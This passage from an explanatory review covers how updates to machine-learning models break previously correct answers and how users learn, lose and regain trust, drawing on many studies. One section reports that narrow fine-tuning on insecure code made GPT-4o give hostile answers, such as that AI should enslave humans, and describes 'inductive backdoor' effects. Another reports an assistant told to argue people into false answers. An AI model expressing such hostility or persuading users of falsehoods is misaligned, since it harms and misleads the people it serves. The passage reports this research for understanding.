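Software companies met the problem when they released new versions of the same model again and again. Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, pointed out that unnecessary changes also make it more expensive to establish that a new version is better. A formula that Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, use for comparing search systems shows the reason. If an update produces *G* gains and *N* negative flips in *n* cases, the standard error of the net gain is

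√[G + N − (G − N)² / n]

The update raised the number of right answers in 1,000 from 900 to 930, with 70 gains and 40 negative flips. The 95% margin on this net gain of 30 is about 20 either way. With 100 gains and 70 negative flips, the net gain would still be 30, but the margin would grow to about 25.

Yan and colleagues compared many pairs of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every update they tried caused some negative flips, in which the new classifier mislabels an image that the old one labelled correctly. Even replacing AlexNet, an early neural network, with a much more accurate successor caused negative flips on 3% of the test images.

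Bansal and colleagues simulated the more ordinary situation in which an organisation gathers more data of the same kind. They trained a first model on 200 records and a second on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second model ranked people by risk more accurately in all six comparisons, but its compatibility with the first (the share of the first model's correct answers that it also got right) ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest figure, for a linear model of hospital deaths, is hard to interpret. If the first model was right on 70% of patients, a second with 40% compatibility could be right on at most 58%, even if it corrected every old error. The accuracy figures measure ranking rather than yes-or-no answers, so some of the changed answers may come from where each model set its cutoff between yes and no.

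Sheng and Lu provide the most detailed figures for language models. They compared five pairs of successive models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six benchmarks and counted the questions that the old version answered correctly but the new version got wrong.

| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
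| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

In the worst case, an updated version of Mistral failed 248 of the 449 mathematics problems that the old version had solved, although its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. After one of the Qwen updates, the model named the howler monkey instead of the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth.

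Some of these losses matter less than they seem to. GPQA questions have four options, and the old versions answered only 28% to 33% of them correctly, so many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses. Losing a lucky guess doesn't mean the model lost knowledge. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025. The rates may well differ for the much larger systems that companies sell today.

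The rate also depends on how much of the output a person uses. Irankhah and Arif tried three neural search programs in place of an older one that matches words. One of them raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the first ten results from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452, and lost only 3.9% of the old successes. For someone who reads only the first result, the same replacement lost 28.6% of the old successes. Smaller changes did less harm. Adjusting one setting of the old program lost 20 or 23 of the 1,600 successes, compared with 63 to 97 for the three replacements.

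### Looking for a warning sign

If some measurable quantity identified the answers likely to have flipped, users could check those and accept the rest. Sheng and Lu tested several such quantities. Some describe only one version, such as the new version's confidence, and others measure how much the two versions' outputs differ on the same question. Each quantity's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped answer above a randomly chosen answer that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

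Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On harder mathematics and programming tasks, measures of the difference between versions often added useful information, probably because a model can assign high confidence to a fluent program that contains a bug. No measure was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped.

These scores cover only the questions the old version had answered correctly, and a user does not know which questions those are. Over all questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence marks answers that are likely to be wrong, and many of those were wrong before the update too. The chemistry result is more encouraging, but it comes from models retrained on fresh samples of the same data, a much milder change than a new product release.

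### Reducing flips during training

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues changed this by adding a penalty to the training objective. Let *L* be the usual loss for an example, which grows as the new model gives less probability to the right answer. The new objective is

L_c = L + λ × [1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0] × L

If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, *L* is 0.51. With λ set to 2, the example counts 0.51 if the old version got it wrong and 1.53 if it got it right. Training therefore puts more weight on keeping the old version's correct answers than on fixing its errors.

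When Bansal and colleagues raised λ on their three datasets, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but further gains came with much larger losses. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account of the same work for developers, recommends plotting accuracy against compatibility and choosing a point on the curve for each application.

Distillation is an alternative in which the new model learns to reproduce the old model's outputs as well as the labels. Plain distillation copies the old mistakes too, so Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to examples that the old model got right. They compared several methods by training the same network design twice on the same data. ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, gave these results, with negative flips as a share of all test images:

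| Method | ImageNet: error | ImageNet: negative flips | iNaturalist: error | iNaturalist: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 41.1% | 7.8% |
| Penalty on new errors | 29.3% | 5.7% | 45.5% | 11.1% |
| Weighted distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 2.7% |
| Ensembles | 26.0% | 1.7% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

The penalty in the second row has the same form as Bansal's. It helped slightly on ImageNet and made results worse on iNaturalist. Bansal and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with the penalty doing better than two forms of distillation. Differences between the old models probably explain much of this. Bansal's old model had seen only 200 examples, and its probabilities were a poor target for a new model to copy, while Yan's old model was as good as its replacement. A large network can also memorise its training images, and putting extra weight on memorised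 images does little to improve its predictions on new ones.

Distillation reduced the new errors in this table, but it also reduced the corrections. On ImageNet, ordinary retraining corrected 6.4% of the images and introduced errors on another 6.4%. With distillation, the new model corrected only 2.1% and introduced errors on 2.4%, so it was close to a copy of the old one. That does no harm when there are no new data to learn from, but an update is normally meant to improve the model. When Ricci and colleagues applied the same kind of distillation to an update that added 50 classes, negative flips fell only from 14.0% to about 12%.

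Their own method, margin-preserving training, is meant to protect the old classes directly. During training it adds a fixed bonus to the raw scores of all the new classes. An old class's score must then exceed the new classes' original scores by a wider margin to count as correct, and this margin remains when the developers remove the bonus for use. The method also distils from two models, the old one and an ordinary new one that the developers must train as well. On CIFAR100 it cut negative flips to 9.3%, compared with 10.6% for a method that distils from eight new models and the old one. The error over all 100 classes was 38.6%, slightly better than the 39.1% of ordinary retraining.

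The overall figure, however, combines a lower error on the old classes with a higher error on the new ones. Half of the test images belong to the old classes, where the error fell from 40.4% to 34.3%, so the error on the new classes must have risen from about 37.8% to 42.8%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives a rise from 37.4% to 40.8%. The method is therefore a poor choice for a commander who asked for retraining because a new vehicle had appeared, since it increases errors on the new classes, which would include that vehicle.

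Image search involves a similar tradeoff. An updated model has to produce descriptions that can be compared with those the old model stored. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained under this constraint often perform worse than models trained without it.

### Combining models

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, so that random differences between training runs partly cancel out. It gave the fewest negative flips and the lowest error in Yan's comparison, but it had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which may be too many for a drone. The old version must be an ensemble too, so the developers have to plan for this before the first release. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes a variant in which two copies of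 a model train side by side, each learning partly from the other. Only one goes into service, so running it takes no more computation than running a single model. On a standard dataset, this reduced the difference between successive retrainings by 35%, about as much as an ensemble of two.

Weight interpolation mixes the parameters of the old and new versions. If a parameter is 0.2 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one, an equal mixture sets it to 0.4. Irankhah and Arif credit Schumann and colleagues with using this method to reduce negative flips while preserving the gains from an update. The result is a single model that runs as fast as either version. But both versions must have the same design, and their parameters must be close enough for the values in between to work. This is more likely after fine-tuning than after training from scratch.

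Organisations can also keep both versions running and choose between their answers. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) chooses by confidence and reports fewer negative flips than with distillation or ensembles. Sheng and Lu had less success sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. In the best of three trials, this repaired 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but they had picked the warning sign after seeing the results. In the other two, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly, because the old version got some cases wrong that the new one had right. Irankhah and Arif merged the old and new search results. On one collection, this reduced broken searches from 97 to 23 but also lowered the net gain from 1,177 to 873. On another, it usually improved both figures.

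All these methods treat every old success alike, although a user relies on some far more than on others. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (Suzuki, 2026) offers a more selective method for decision trees, which are models made of readable if-then rules. Retraining can change the rule behind an answer without changing the answer, so Suzuki penalises changes to the rules. Developers can restrict the penalty to cases in which a user has particular confidence. For the operator who trusts the detector by day, they would protect the rules for day images and let those for night images change, but someone would first have to find out what she trusts.

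### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Users of a commercial chat assistant may not know that it has been updated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4 also produced far fewer programs that ran without edits.

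Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, objected that the tests measured behaviour rather than ability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped even correct code from running. The first draft of the prime-number test had contained only primes, so a version that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested numbers that were not prime, the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "not prime". They interpreted this to mean that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed the model's usual answer.

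The objection about the programs is convincing, but the one about primes is only partly so. The scores of 84% in March and 51% in June come from a revised test in which half of the numbers were prime. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on that test, which could explain the June score but not the March one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to the June version's failure to work through the problem step by step when asked to. The June version may therefore have kept an ability that the old instructions no longer brought out.

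The distinction between a lost habit and a lost ability matters to developers, because a habit is easier to restore. It is less useful to a user with an established way of asking, who gets worse answers in either case until somebody finds a better way to ask. Tests on fixed questions cannot fully separate the two explanations, because they sample only a few of the ways a person might use the system.

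### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a small, specialised set of examples can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which developers may not expect. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selection of open questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

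The code alone was not enough to cause this. Fine-tuning on the same code did not produce the effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered, and a person checking the code for errors would have seen no difference between the two sets. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reported such answers in up to half of cases for some models. The researchers chose the test questions because they brought out the behaviour, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary user would meet it.

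Harmless data can have similar effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the harmful behaviour. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and developers who add programming examples will naturally test the new version on programming. In the model trained on insecure code, the programming output gave no sign of how the model would respond on other subjects.

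## Experiments on how people learn where an unchanging system fails

The harm from an update depends partly on how well users had learned where the old version failed. Researchers have studied this learning mainly with short online games, in which a system gives advice, the participant accepts or rejects it, and the researchers control when the advice is wrong.

### Simple and irregular errors

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers inspected objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an imaginary assembly line. A system called Marvin labelled each object as defective or sound, and the worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so it paid to accept only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance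 of being right. The researchers decided at random what made an object defective, so workers could not learn to do the task themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

One worker's decisions show how uneven this learning can be. Marvin was wrong on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost money several times on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

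Workers scored higher when one simple rule described all of Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when they had to learn two ("red and square, or small and circular"). Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, since each feature adds possible explanations for an error.

Workers found irregular errors even harder to learn. In some versions of the game, Marvin was wrong on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but always right on objects that did not. Workers still improved, and nearly all of them made the best choice by the end. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. The share of workers making the best choice in that version stayed close to half.

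This fits the earlier example of the operator whose new detector makes errors without any visible sign. But the payments may explain part of the result. When Marvin is right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its label earns an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so a cautious worker who always pressed the button gave up very little. When Marvin is always right on those objects, accepting its label earns 4 cents.

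Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who had not tried. This probably also excluded some who had tried but never found the rule, so the results describe the better learners.

Users who know when a system fails can override it or change the conditions so that it keeps working. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted faults in a computer-controlled force. With one fault, the force stopped attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the system. Similarly, a drone operator who knows that a detector fails at steep camera angles could change the flight path.

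### Confident errors and lost trust

Marvin's errors followed the same pattern throughout, but Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied a system that behaved well, gave a few wrong answers with high confidence, and then behaved well again. They divided 297 people into nine groups and showed each person about 60 questions, each with a simulated system's answer and its stated confidence. The questions were fictional, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether the answer was correct.

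In its normal state, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 normal ones. These participants bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal answers. In an analysis that compared each participant's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents.

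Other groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers. The bets and judgments below come from the last 20 questions, long after the errors had stopped. The winnings are counted from question 19 onward.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Correct judgments | Winnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
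| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the effect of a single error on bets was not statistically significant. By the end, people who saw five errors had relearned to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones almost as well as the control group. But they were still less willing to act on that knowledge, and bet 1.5 cents less.

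Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as lasting damage to trust, but some of the caution was reasonable. In the normal state, about a quarter of all answers had a confidence above 70%, and all of these were right. By the last question, a participant in the five-error group would have seen about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones at that level, while a control participant would have seen no wrong ones. Somebody in the five-error group who kept count would expect such answers to be right about 74% of the time. A participant could justify returning to the old bets only by concluding that the fault had ended, and participants weren't told that it had.

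Underconfidence reduced trust less than overconfidence did. After the system gave five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%, participants' bets fell less than after five confident errors. They still won only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, almost as little as the 4.0 cents won by participants who saw the confident errors.

Another experiment mixed trivia with mathematics questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the faulty type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the system had not changed. Participants did distinguish between the types, which is the specificity that Lee and See ask for, but bets on the unchanged type still fell by more than half as much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar tendency. People expected a system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were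 not, and they only partly learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. An operator who sees a detector fail in snow may therefore also start to doubt it in the desert. The betting experiment probably made the distinction easier than it would be in the field, because each question was labelled by type.

### Confidence, explanations and other aids

Designers have tried to speed up this learning by giving users more information. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with a system's help did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores). They did worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither showing the system's confidence nor adding explanations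 made a significant difference to these results.

The aids may still be useful despite that finding, because the analysis compares different experiments with different tasks, and an aid may help in one and do harm in another. The analysis also measures the team's performance, which can improve even if users learn nothing about where the system fails. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. People would also reach 69% if they accepted the system's answer on a random 78% of the reviews and used their own judgment on the rest. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, the system was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Choosing at random between the system's answers and their own could not have raised people's accuracy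 above 81%, so they must have had some idea of when to follow the system.

Teams generally followed this pattern. They did better than both the person and the system alone when the person was better (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the system alone when the system was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, users will find it hardest to catch the errors of a system that is better than they are.

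A better test of an aid measures how often users accept the system's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. An aid helps users match their reliance to the system's correctness only if it widens the gap between these two rates. If both rates rise but the gap doesn't widen, the aid has only increased reliance.

By this test, displaying confidence can help considerably. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a system's answers to a visual puzzle, along with its confidence in each answer. Participants judged whether each answer was right and were immediately told the truth. When the confidence scores were roughly accurate, the share of right answers that participants accepted rose from 72% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 90% in the last ten, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. Another group saw an overconfident system,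 for which the best rule was to reject any answer with a stated confidence below about 75%. This group accepted 62% of the system's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

People can therefore correct for a system that exaggerates, provided that it always exaggerates in the same way. Dhuliawala and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues which concludes that uncalibrated confidence can even improve joint performance. The slow recovery in Dhuliawala and colleagues' own experiment does not contradict this, because the system's confidence was misleading for only five questions, and a correction that fitted those would have been wrong for the rest. Li and Steyvers found that people had more trouble when higher confidence meant that the system was more likely to be wrong. In that group, 44% of participants were still judging poorly in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than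 15% in each of the other groups. The system's confidence in their experiment was also unusually informative, since an ideal participant could have used it to judge 97% of the answers correctly. No amount of practice would make that possible with the unfamiliar aircraft that a classifier confidently misnamed.

Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, cites evidence that they can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. An arrow pointing to the wheels of a supposed truck might meet this condition, since the operator can look at the wheels. A list of the image textures that influenced the detector probably would not, because checking it would take longer than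 examining the image.

Another approach is to teach users about failures before they start. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how accurate a system is on particular groups of cases, which requires first finding the groups where it does badly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) applies the idea to language models and suggests that some descriptions of failures are harder than others to apply to an actual question. It recommends testing whether users can predict errors rather than whether the team becomes more accurate. This is sensible, since the team's accuracy revealed little in the hotel experiment. The evidence that such teaching improves the match is still thin. The combat game shows that knowing a failure rule helps, but it does not show that a briefing can convey the rule. Bansal and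 colleagues also suggest giving users a running record of the errors they have seen, which might let them cope with more complicated patterns.

Designers can also ask users to decide before they see the system's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that such prompts reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which prompts to think first may even have worsened automation bias. Even when users accept fewer wrong answers, experiments also need to measure whether they still accept right ones, because users who have already committed to an answer may become more reluctant to accept the system's. They would then rely on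 the system less without matching their reliance more closely to its accuracy.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Participants in the three learning games found out after every round whether the system had been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this feedback. Their participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chat assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

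In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The second figure is high, but participants had felt least sure about this question, and about 40% would have been expected to change their answer by chance. The students had noticed the errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was wrong, they rated the consistently wrong one 5.6 and the consistently right one 3.0.

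*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes between feedback that fails to change what a person believes about a system, feedback that changes the belief too little, and feedback that changes the belief but not the behaviour. Many of these students seem to fit the last case, as did Dhuliawala's cautious bettors, though in the other direction. A commander who asks operators whether they trust a system may therefore learn little about how they use it.

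Without feedback, the students could not tell the assistants apart. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which they interpret as no advantage for the better assistant. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two of the later ones ended with a question on which participants felt sure of their answer. The researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade people of falsehoods, so it may have defended its errors more skilfully than an ordinary system would. But a vehicle detector can mislead its operator without arguing, because the operator often has no other information about what is on the ground.

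Another experiment more closely resembles a commander's choice. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by a diagram-drawing tool, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

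If the tool kept failing at the rate people had seen, it would be worth 45 cents in the best case and 25 in the worst, a drop of 44%, but bids fell by only 22%. The smaller drop is partly reasonable, because ten attempts are weak evidence and success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. A commander deciding where to use a detector needs to know where it fails, but the average bid does not show whether people had learned which diagrams to avoid.

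The experiments differ from working life in other ways too. Li and Steyvers' participants typically finished in about nine minutes, and Dhuliawala's in about seven. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction to an error. Longer gaps might also give people time to forget what they had learned. The stakes were a few cents, and gains and losses in the betting game were equal, whereas a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

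Most participants in these games were members of the public or students. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results from many experiments, including some with doctors, and found no significant difference between types of participant. Professional experience may still matter when people learn a particular system over months.

The simulated systems were also wrong far more often than most organisations would accept. Li and Steyvers' system failed half the time, so each participant saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. An operator whose detector is wrong on 5% of images would have to learn the correct answer for about 500 images to see 25 errors.

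## Experiments on how people respond to an update

People can learn where a fixed system fails if its errors follow a visible rule and they learn the correct answer each time. Other experiments test how this learning is affected when the system changes partway through, or when people are only told that it has changed.

### An update in the middle of a game

The main evidence that a more accurate system can make its users perform worse comes from a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They ran it on CAJA, a platform they had built for assembly-line games like the one with Marvin. In each cycle, workers decided whether to accept the system's answer, and they learned from experience where it failed. At cycle 75, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. Some replacements were compatible with the old version, while others made new errors on objects where workers had learned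 to trust the system.

According to Microsoft, teams benefited from the higher accuracy of compatible updates, but an incompatible update lowered the team's performance even though the system had improved. Performance later settled again as workers adapted.

The payments in the Marvin game help to explain the drop. Suppose a new version starts to fail on a kind of object for which a worker has learned to accept the system's answers. Each such object used to earn her 4 cents and now costs her 16, a difference of 20 cents. If the new version also fixes a kind of object on which she used to override the system, she gains only 4 cents on each, and only once she realises that she can accept those answers. It therefore takes five corrected answers to make up for one new error. She is also likely to discover the new errors first, because a loss of 16 cents is easier to notice than a missed gain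 of 4 cents.

Recovery time depends on how often the new errors occur and how simple their pattern is. The Marvin worker described earlier made most of her mistakes before round 45. Relearning could take about as long, or longer, since a worker has to give up an old rule as well as find a new one. The game makes relearning unusually easy, however, because each mistake immediately costs the worker money. Because the researchers chose where the new errors would fall, the experiment shows that an update can harm a team in this way, but not how often ordinary updates do.

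### Whether people notice an unannounced change

Many users get no clear signal, such as losing money, that a model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people could detect a change from the output alone. They recruited 252 people online and asked them to identify soldiers and others in portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, a face recognition model produced a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant marked those that showed the same person. Each participant did eight searches, each using one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 and 2021, chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search.

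The two models were very different, as the first two rows of this table show. The other rows describe the participants.

| | 2017 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faces on the list | 378 | 20 |
| Share of the true matches that the model retrieved | 54% | 76% |
| Participants' rating of the model's accuracy (−100 to 100) | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| Share of the matches on the list that participants found | 56.1% | 62.6% |
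| Share of the participants' matches that were right | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| False matches accepted when the list held no true one | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Participants judged whether the model had changed between consecutive searches in 1,764 pairs, and they judged 48.9% of the pairs correctly. They reported a change in 57.0% of the pairs where the model had changed and in 61.6% of those where it had not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed. A simpler reading is that participants tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. The figures imply that it changed in about 56% of the pairs, so somebody who always answered "different" would have been right more often than the average participant.

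Participants could see evidence of a change on the screen, which showed the number of results and the waiting time for both searches side by side. For some participants, the researchers slowed one of the models by 12 seconds. Neither the number of results nor the waiting time had a significant effect on participants' answers. They seem to have relied on how accurate each list looked. The paper reports a strong statistical link between these impressions and the answers, but it describes the direction of the link in two opposite ways, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

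Participants rated the newer model as more accurate but could not tell when they were using it, because ratings varied enormously from one search to the next. The averages and the test statistic imply a typical spread of about 56 points, compared with a gap of 15 points between the models. A random search with the new model would therefore get a higher rating than a random search with the old one only about 58% of the time. A person comparing two searches would not clearly see the difference that appears in an average over 2,016. Most searches also involved a different portrait, so a participant who saw a poor list could not know whether the model was worse or the face was harder. A drone operator has the same problem when a new version arrives in the week that the unit moves to new terrain.

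With the newer model, participants spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled past about 12 fewer faces and were more willing to call a face a match. Participants who believed the model had changed scrolled past only two more faces on average, and they did not take more time or compare more pairs of portraits. Merely suspecting an update does not seem to make people check more carefully. But the test is weak, because participants had done only a few searches, with nobody telling them which matches were right, and so had few settled habits for a suspected change to upset. Doctors or operators who have used one version for a year might react more strongly.

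Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement in participants' work as minimal, because participants found 62.6% of the matches on the newer model's lists, compared with 56.1% on the older model's. But this measure leaves out the matches that never reached the lists. If the older model retrieved 54% of the true matches and participants found 56.1% of those, together they found about 30% of all matches. For the newer model, the figure is about 48%. The calculation is rough, since the percentages are averages over somewhat different sets of searches, but it suggests that people benefited greatly from an update they did not notice. They had learned little about the old model that the new one could contradict, and the new one showed them more of the right faces.

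### Knowing that something has changed

In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in Civil War portraits. In April 2023, the site added the newer model next to the older one, with a button to switch between them. The users knew that one model was new but not how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and wanted both for the remaining 19.

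The diaries contain many conflicting theories about how the two models differed. Some users thought that the old model took soldiers' caps into account. One suspected that the new model could read text in the photographs. Another found the new model faster, although both took the same time and the new one just returned a shorter list. Users also disagreed about which model was better at matching hair and facial features. One user found a clear negative flip, a match that the old model ranked second and the new one left out. A few users dealt with the uncertainty sensibly by running both models, which they could do only because the site had kept the old one.

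Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such reactions are. The diaries show that people who know the old version well may still not work out where the errors have moved, even when they know about the update and can compare both versions at their own pace. Working that out requires looking at many cases with known answers, and each volunteer had looked at only ten.

A notice might still affect how much people trust the system. *Assessing Policy Updates* states that just telling users about an update can help repair their trust after failures, and cites an experiment with 300 people. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) report that experiment in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. Half of the participants classified shapes and half classified animals, with advice from a simulated system. Some items were familiar, such as a circle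 or a cat, and others were unfamiliar, such as a markhor or an invented shape called a "Scleratice". Participants could easily tell when the system was wrong about familiar items, but they judged its answers on unfamiliar items correctly about half the time.

The system was right on eight of the first ten items, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, every group but one saw one of four messages from the system: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement that its model had been updated. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set of ten.

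Eight errors in ten answers lowered the average trust rating from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. When accuracy recovered, trust recovered only partly among participants who received no message. Participants who read that the model had been updated ended up about 0.7 points higher than that group in both tasks, a difference about as large as the initial drop. The update message raised trust more than a promise or a denial did, and brought it above its starting level.

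Participants saw much more than a bare notice, though. The message also included an acknowledgment that their trust had fallen and a hope that they would trust the system again, and a six-second pause made the update seem real. The system then improved for every group. Nobody who read about an update went on to get bad advice, so the experiment cannot show whether people would recognize a false announcement.

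Some of the restored trust was reasonable. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants stayed cautious long after a run of confident errors, and they had no information that the fault had been fixed. An update notice provides that information, and a person who believes it has good reason to give the earlier errors less weight. But a return to 80% accuracy would at most justify a return to the original level of trust. The trust above that level was a response to the word "update", and the system's last ten answers did not justify it.

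Pareek and colleagues also found that people used the familiar items to judge the unfamiliar ones. The odds that a participant would accept an answer about an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if the system had just been right about a familiar one. This rule is sensible when the system's accuracy on both kinds of item rises and falls together, as it broadly did here, but it may fail after an update. A new detector could find more vehicles on open ground, where the operator can check its answers, and fewer under trees, where she cannot. If she followed the same rule, she would trust its answers under trees more, even though they had become less accurate.

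### When the explanations change

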